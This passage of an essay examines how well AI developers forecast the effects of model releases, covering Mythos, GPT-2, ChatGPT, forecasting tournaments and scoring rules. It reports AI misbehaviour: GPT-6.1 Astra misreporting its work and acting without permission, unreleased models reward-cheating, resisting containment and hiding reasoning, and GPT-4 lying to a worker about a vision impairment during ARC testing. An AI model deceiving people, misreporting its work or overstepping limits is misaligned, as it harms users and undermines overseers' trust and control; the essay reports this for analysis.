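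Anthropic's forecast is still difficult to judge. The company said large attacks would become more likely but gave no number, so a bad year doesn't fully confirm the forecast, and a quiet one would not have refuted it. Most of the autumn's trouble also seems to have involved other models. The events support Anthropic's view of where the technology was going, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened if it had simply released Mythos in April.

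### Does the GPT-2 comparison hold?

The two releases were similar in that each company announced a model and its dangers together, gave selected outsiders access, and made a similar model available to everyone within the year. Three people credited on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement later co-founded Anthropic. Both models were also described as "too dangerous to release", although neither company used that phrase in its announcement.

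Anthropic and OpenAI had very different evidence for their warnings. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* stresses that Anthropic could point to software flaws that others confirmed and repaired, while OpenAI had striking samples of prose. Anthropic had also compared Mythos with its earlier model, Opus 4.6, in a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

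There was also evidence that criminals were already using weaker models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. In contrast, OpenAI found only talk about misusing GPT-2. Mythos also supplied a skill that few attackers had, the ability to find and exploit serious flaws, whereas propagandists in 2019 already had plenty of text.

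An article in Fortune (2026) noted in April that AI already let people with little technical skill attack thousands of systems at once. If attackers could do so much without Mythos, keeping it from them would remove only part of the danger. This is a reason to doubt how much the restriction achieved, but not to think that the danger was imaginary, which is what people usually mean when they compare Mythos to GPT-2.

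Anthropic's release was also easier to reverse. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights and could not recall them. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos and Fable 5 private, so it could tighten or loosen access as it learned more. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to the risk of Anthropic's models, although the publicity was similar.

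### Models the public never gets

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it at the end of September. The model was due to run ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. It was less lazy than its predecessor, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the limits of a task.

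Pearl compares the model to a faulty product that its maker sensibly didn't ship. That seems right, and it is an encouraging contrast with April 2025, when OpenAI had good scores and released the flattering version of GPT-4o although a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, and in 2026 it stopped one for that reason.

Outsiders could not check the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the halt but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what the two failed criteria meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

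When a developer cancels a release, its forecast will probably never be tested in public, because the release would have been the test. A company could hold back ten models as dangerous and have the same public record whether it was right about all ten or none. Its critics couldn't show that the models were harmless either. The developer can still test capability in private, as OpenAI did with honesty and permission, but uptake and societal effect depend on the public, so forecasts about them remain guesses.

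The same problem affects the fears that Anthropic and OpenAI employees voiced that November about unreleased models. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, they said that the models were hard to contain in tests, cheated to earn rewards during training, and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some thought that the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Liu quotes Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, as saying that many insiders he knew had gone from optimism to silence since June.

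These people know the models well, but so did the staff who worried about GPT-2. One reason for caution is that they use AI under unusual conditions. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. Parekh estimates that this is ten times what the heaviest user of a $200 monthly subscription could get in the same time, and about fifty times what a typical subscriber uses. An employee who correctly judges what a model does with that much computing power could still be wrong about what it would do for the public.

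But the employees fear what the models might do on their own more than what users might do with them, and that danger exists before a release. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the year's most serious incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Accidents inside the companies could therefore confirm part of the forecast, but months without accidents would not show that the models were safe to release.

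Restricted access and a competitor's release of a similar model provide further partial tests, but trusted partners are the people least likely to misuse a model, and a competitor's version may have different safeguards. Precautions can also hide a danger by preventing the harm that would have revealed it. For example, attackers can no longer use the flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired. The delay of GPT-2 may have hidden a danger in the same way.

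### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

Research on other kinds of warning suggests that false alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, probably because residents had learned to ignore them. This may not apply to AI models, because warnings about them have been few and concern different dangers, while people in one place hear many tornado warnings from the same source.

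InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic restricted Mythos, Reddit users brought up GPT-2 and asked whether the talk was hype. Marcus brought up GPT-2 for the same purpose in June. Government officials still met banks within weeks, a much stronger response than any that followed the GPT-2 announcement. Willison knew the history and distrusted the publicity, but he supported the restriction because of the evidence.

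An example shows roughly how a past false alarm should affect one's response to a new warning. Suppose that before 2019 someone took a developer's warning to mean a 40 percent chance of serious harm, and that GPT-2 reduced this to 25 percent, or odds of one to three. Independent testers then report results that are six times as likely if the new warning is sound as if it isn't. This raises the odds to two to one, or a 67 percent chance. Without GPT-2, the same results would have raised the chance to 80 percent. The false alarm still lowers the estimate, but the new evidence changes it much more.

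A false alarm does the most harm when a developer offers no evidence, because listeners then have only its record to go on. The anonymous fears of November 2026 are closer to this situation than the Mythos warning was, because the employees can't publish their tests and readers who have heard such warnings before have little to weigh besides that record. Anyone who wants to be believed about an unreleased model has a strong reason to let outsiders examine it.

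It also matters whose record we count. GPT-2 was one false alarm, raised by a group that included several future founders of Anthropic. Most of that group had left OpenAI by 2026, so the episode is very weak evidence about the company's judgement that year. People don't hold Tay against Microsoft's later announcements. The public seems to remember exaggerated danger longer than exaggerated safety, perhaps because false alarms are easier to laugh at.

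### The releases nobody remembers

These cases are all here because something surprising happened, so they are a poor sample of releases in general. Suppose developers have made 200 notable releases, and their private forecasts of the number of users were wrong by a factor of ten or more for 5 percent of them, or ten releases. A history based on news coverage would include most of those ten and hardly any of the other 190, and a reader would conclude that developers are very bad at forecasting.

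News coverage also favours some errors over others. People notice when servers fail under unexpected demand or a model does unexpected harm, but companies quietly drop products that attract too few users, and a model shelved for no good reason leaves nothing to report. The apparent habit of underestimating the public may therefore partly reflect which mistakes become visible. Bing's unchanged market share suggests that people may have forgotten many errors in the other direction.

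Some releases went about as their developers expected. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it limited how many messages paying users could send and said it expected to be severely short of capacity, which it was. Before training finished, it had also predicted some of the model's test results from much smaller versions. OpenAI's earlier release of DALL-E 2, an image generator, also went ahead without a crash or a withdrawal. The company began gradually admitting people from a waiting list in April 2022, relaxed some restrictions as its filters improved, and opened the service to everyone in September, when 1.5 million people were using it.

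Even these successes are uncertain, because OpenAI published no forecast of how many people would use either product. "Severely short of capacity" would have been accurate with twice the demand or half of it. OpenAI hardly needed to predict how many people would use DALL-E 2, because it controlled the number through a waiting list. That is an advantage of gradual access, but it makes the smooth launch weak evidence of good forecasting. Nobody can work out how often developers misjudge their releases until developers record their expectations before each launch, including the launches that turn out to be uneventful.

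## Can the effects of a release be forecast better?

Developers could probably forecast the effects of their releases better, mainly by admitting how wide the range of possible outcomes is. Forecasters have had mixed success predicting what AI models will be able to do, and they have a much shorter record of predicting how people will use them. Forecasts of a single release's effects are rarer still, because developers seldom write any down. OpenAI tried forecasting the effects of releasing GPT-4 but published only part of the result.

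### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI worried that a strong new model would push other laboratories to hurry. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) called this "acceleration risk", which included lower safety standards, the spread of bad habits among developers and the earlier arrival of more powerful AI. OpenAI recruited people with good results in forecasting competitions to predict how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way it sold the model would affect concrete signs of such a race. They expected several changes to reduce the risk, including waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3.

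OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without the extra delay, though the company had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of the same worry. The launch wasn't especially quiet either, as OpenAI broadcast a live demonstration and gave ChatGPT's paying users access the same day.

The company added that it had learned from recent releases that quiet publicity may do little "when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It didn't name ChatGPT, but it had announced ChatGPT with only a blog post and a few tweets. Google declared its "code red" three weeks later. Even when a developer keeps its announcement modest, users can still publicize the release by posting screenshots.

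OpenAI called the method experimental and didn't publish the forecasters' probabilities or the signs of a race they considered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the forecasters expected six more months to make a large or a slight difference. The report also predicted that GPT-4's international impact would come mostly through higher demand for competing products in other countries. That was plausible, but nobody can show that it was wrong because it included no number or date.

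### Forecasts about a choice

OpenAI also faced an unusually difficult kind of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional and causal ones. "Will Google release a chatbot by June?" is an ordinary question. "If OpenAI waits, will Google release one by June?" is conditional. OpenAI wanted to know whether waiting would make Google less likely to release one, which is a causal question.

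A forecast of what will happen if a developer releases a model on a given date can be scored only if the developer releases it then. OpenAI launched in March, so nobody can score a forecast of what would have followed a launch in September. Even forecasters with a good record on such conditional questions could mislead a developer about the effects of waiting, because the circumstances that lead it to wait may also affect what its rivals do.

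Suppose a developer's rivals are close behind half the time and far behind the other half. The developer delays its release in 80 percent of the cases where they are far behind and 20 percent of the cases where they are close. Rivals rush out a model 20 percent of the time when they are far behind and 70 percent when they are close, whether or not the developer delays. A rush will then follow 30 percent of the delays and 60 percent of the prompt releases. Delaying has no effect on the risk of a rush in this example, but accurate forecasts of 30 and 60 percent would make it look as if delaying halves that risk.

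A game lets researchers separate the two kinds of question. Alexander describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that uses the strategy game Freeciv to study how well people and machines predict. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what the change caused. The music experiment with its eight "worlds" had a similar advantage, but a developer can launch a chatbot only once.

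### Who forecasts best?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject specialists and superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent and specialists 24.6 percent.

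Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the present trend would continue. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

Few of the resolved questions were about how widely people would use a technology. One that came close was how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The answer was 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, 32 times too high, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, 60 times too high. These errors are about as large as the one OpenAI's staff made about ChatGPT, but in the opposite direction. Forecasters would have had a better chance of getting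 both right if they had considered the obstacles to each, since somebody had to build and pay for the carbon machines, while ChatGPT's visitors needed only a browser.

In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI capability, use and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| What the survey asked about the end of 2025 | Kind of question | Median forecast | Result |
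|---|---|---|---|
| Research problems in machine learning (human experts score 1) | Capability | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | Capability | 40% | 40.7% |
| Programming problems | Capability | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | Capability | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity exercises | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Use | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
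| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | Societal effect | 2% | 0.625% |

The capability forecasts look much better than the other two partly because most of these test scores can't go above 100 percent, while revenue has no upper limit. Forecasters expected scores on the cybersecurity exercises to rise by 27 percentage points, and they rose by 47, so the forecasters foresaw 57 percent of the improvement. They foresaw 44 percent of the growth in revenue from the figure the survey gave them, which isn't much worse.

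That starting figure for revenue was also out of date. Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure and the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters expected, the forecast would still have been too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. They still underestimated how much people would pay for AI, and overestimated how many would call technology the country's biggest problem. People who take AI very seriously can apparently underestimate some of its effects while overestimating others, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

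Developers may be among the better forecasters of capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. People can forecast capability well and reception poorly, so it is less surprising that OpenAI could know its models well and still misjudge how they would be received.

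Forecasters are now asked about AI's effects on society more often, but most of those questions can't be settled yet. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated the impact it expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Within nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely moved. Nobody will know until 2040 whether the new ratings are more accurate than the old ones.

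The same survey included one capability question that would be settled much sooner. It asked for the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, so the public's forecast for December was already too low.

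The 2022 tournament found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on such short-term questions and their views of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't help in choosing whose long-term forecasts to trust. So no evidence yet shows which group best predicts uptake or societal effects, and a developer would do well to ask all of them. It could then take the median and check it against the trend.

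Neither taking the median of many forecasts nor extrapolating a trend would have worked well for ChatGPT. A median cancels out errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff guessed too low. Extrapolating a trend requires past data about similar users, which OpenAI lacked.

Outside forecasts have become cheap now that AI forecasters score close to professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In spring 2025 the gap was about 20 points. Hiring superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to Alexander. OpenAI had two weeks' notice for ChatGPT, so it could hardly have used them.

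AI forecasters were much worse at conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. They also seem to be less successful at forecasting AI itself. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. That summer, the best human and AI forecasters had given this a 5 percent chance of happening by the end of the year.

### What small trials can show

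A trial is a good way to find out what kinds of failure a model is capable of, because one example is enough. Before GPT-4's launch, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it couldn't. But during the tests the model asked a worker on a website for odd jobs to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, so a small test was enough to show that GPT-4 could deceive someone in this way.

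Such a trial doesn't show how often people will run into the problem. Other testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research. OpenAI noted that these testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this. They measured what the model could do, but the risk also depends on how many people want such weapons and can get the materials.

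Testers may also see a different model from the one the public gets. The Alignment Research Center had only earlier versions of GPT-4 and couldn't train them further, while the launched version had improvements that might have affected the result. The center called its testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) was not enough by itself.

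Even a fairly large trial can fail to reveal a way that people will misuse a model. If none of 1,000 testers misuses it in a particular way, as many as 3 in 1,000 people might still do so, because a trial of that size would miss misuse that common about one time in 20. Among 10 million users, that would be 30,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the testers resemble the eventual users, which friends of the staff and hired specialists rarely do.

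Some effects appear only when many people use the same system. OpenAI gave the example of banks that all consult GPT-4 about financial risk. Each might get sensible advice, but if all the advice has the same blind spot, the banks could get into trouble together. A trial at one bank would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a teacher can deal with one suspiciously good essay far more easily than with a class in which half the essays might be machine-written.

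A developer could foresee more of a release's effects by testing it with whole groups instead of separate individuals. If OpenAI had first opened ChatGPT to every student at one university, it would probably have heard from teachers within days. It would also have seen whether friends passed the program on to each other, which 50 scattered testers could not show. One university would still be a poor guide to offices or other countries, and screenshots would soon have leaked. But the trial might have given schools a week's warning that students would use ChatGPT for homework, which they did not get.

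### Measuring after the release

Iterative deployment can work with imperfect forecasts if the developer measures what happens and can still change course. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Developers now measure the use of their models in far more detail than they did in 2022. In September 2025, OpenAI's researchers and outside economists published a study of how people use ChatGPT. Software sorted a large sample of conversations by topic and purpose so that no person had to read them. Most were unrelated to work, and people asked for practical advice, information and help with writing much more often than for computer code. Anthropic's Economic Index, begun in February 2025, sorts conversations with its model Claude by occupational task. It also distinguishes users who hand over a whole task from those who work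 through it with the model. Programming is far more common in these conversations than in ChatGPT's, so either company would mispredict the use of its next release if it relied on the other's data.

These studies show what people ask for but not the effects that follow, such as whether a pupil learned from ChatGPT's essay or handed it in unread. To tell the difference, researchers would need exam results from similar schools with and without access, and few schools have been without it since 2022. The best time to collect baseline data is before a release. This is another reason to forecast the effects, since even a poor forecast can help researchers decide what to measure.

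OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. Like OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3, these reports can reveal schemes that nobody at the company had imagined. They are much less useful for estimating how common misuse is, because they cover only the people the company caught, and a rise in cases may just mean better detection. They also leave out anyone who runs a downloaded model. A developer can use the reports to list harms its next forecast should cover, but not to estimate how likely those harms are.

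In its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI urged governments to monitor more systematically how AI was spreading and affecting society, and how fast the systems were improving. Five years later, Jack Clark had come to oppose several stronger proposals, such as licences for developing AI, but he still supported this one. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, he argued that much of AI policy depends on different assumptions about how quickly particular abilities will advance, so having more people track those abilities helps whatever happens.

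Governments seem to have done more to measure what AI models can do than to track their spread. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models in detail, and in 2025 OpenAI listed partnerships with it and with its American counterpart. Official figures on use are cruder. Since 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI, which helps to count users but shows little about what changes as a result. Clark's account of his efforts since 2019 consists mostly of proposals, testimony to Congress and requests for funding. He also mentions teams at Anthropic that study societal impacts and dangerous capabilities, so companies are still collecting much of the evidence about their own products.

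### A forecast that others could score

A release forecast would be a short document with numbers and dates, finished before launch. The one below is an invented example of what a member of OpenAI's staff might have written on 29 November 2022. Nobody has published a firm user count for ChatGPT's first month, so the table assumes 10 million, which fits the million users after five days and the 30 million or more after two months.

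| Entry | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the first month, 80% range | 20,000 to 500,000 | 10 million (assumed) |
| Three commonest unplanned uses | Jokes and poems, role-play, medical questions | Requires a sorted sample of conversations |
| A large school system blocks ChatGPT by 31 March 2023 | 10% | Yes, New York City in January |
| Google opens a rival chatbot to the public by 31 March 2023 | 20% | Yes, Bard in March |
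| OpenAI withdraws ChatGPT within 30 days because of its answers | 25% | No |

An 80 percent range is one that the forecaster expects to contain the true figure four times out of five. A fair score has to penalise misses, but also ranges so wide that they are useless. One standard method adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing it. User numbers can vary by factors of thousands, so it makes sense to measure both in powers of ten:

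score = log₁₀(top ÷ bottom) + 10 × (distance outside the range, in powers of ten).

Lower scores are better. The 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20 percent chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed. Here the width is 1.4 and the outcome is 20 times the top of the range, or 1.3 powers of ten above it, so the score is 1.4 + (10 × 1.3) = 14.4. A range from 20,000 to 20 million would have contained the outcome and scored 3. A range from one user to a billion would also have contained it, but would have scored 9 because it is so wide.

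The wider range would also have been more useful before the launch, because someone who had written "20 million" in a planning document would have had to consider whether the servers could handle the load and how schools and Google would respond.

For the yes-or-no entries, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. The schools entry scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, the Google entry 0.64 and the withdrawal entry about 0.06. The average is 0.50, while someone who answered 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25. The score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that the chance is *q* but writes *p* expects a penalty of

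*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Unplanned uses need a cruder measure, such as how many of the three predicted uses are among the most common unplanned ones in a random sample of conversations. The developer would have to define the categories and list the planned uses beforehand, since a category as broad as "writing" would match almost anything. Other entries also need exact wording. For example, Google at first opened Bard only to people on a waiting list in two countries, and honest judges could disagree about whether that counts as "the public". Someone outside the company should settle such questions.

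It is hard to judge a forecaster from a single forecast, and this one is unfair because it is easy to choose revealing questions once the answers are known. Even ten launches aren't many, since a developer whose 80 percent ranges were perfectly calibrated would still have a 12 percent chance of seeing six or fewer of ten outcomes fall inside them. The records would become informative after several years, or sooner if several developers used the same form.

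### Why developers might not publish one

A developer that releases a model after publishing a 10 percent chance of some serious harm gives a future plaintiff written proof that it foresaw the harm. Journalists would probably turn the figure into a headline, as they did with OpenAI's much vaguer warning in 2019. Competitors would learn what to prepare for from a forecast of user numbers, which could also move the company's share price. A detailed list of likely misuses might even inspire someone to attempt one.

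Publishing a forecast could also distort it. Staff who know that outsiders will read it may understate the probabilities of harm, and a company can make its user forecast come true by limiting sign-ups. The release plan should include any such limit, and the length of the waiting list should be listed separately.

Delaying publication would remove some of these problems. The developer could give the forecast to an outside body, or publish only a digital fingerprint of it. This is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. A year later the developer would publish the forecast, and anyone could check it against the code. Lawyers could still demand the forecast in a lawsuit, so some companies would prefer not to write one. The fingerprints would also have to cover every launch, because a company that could choose which forecasts to reveal would reveal the good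 ones.
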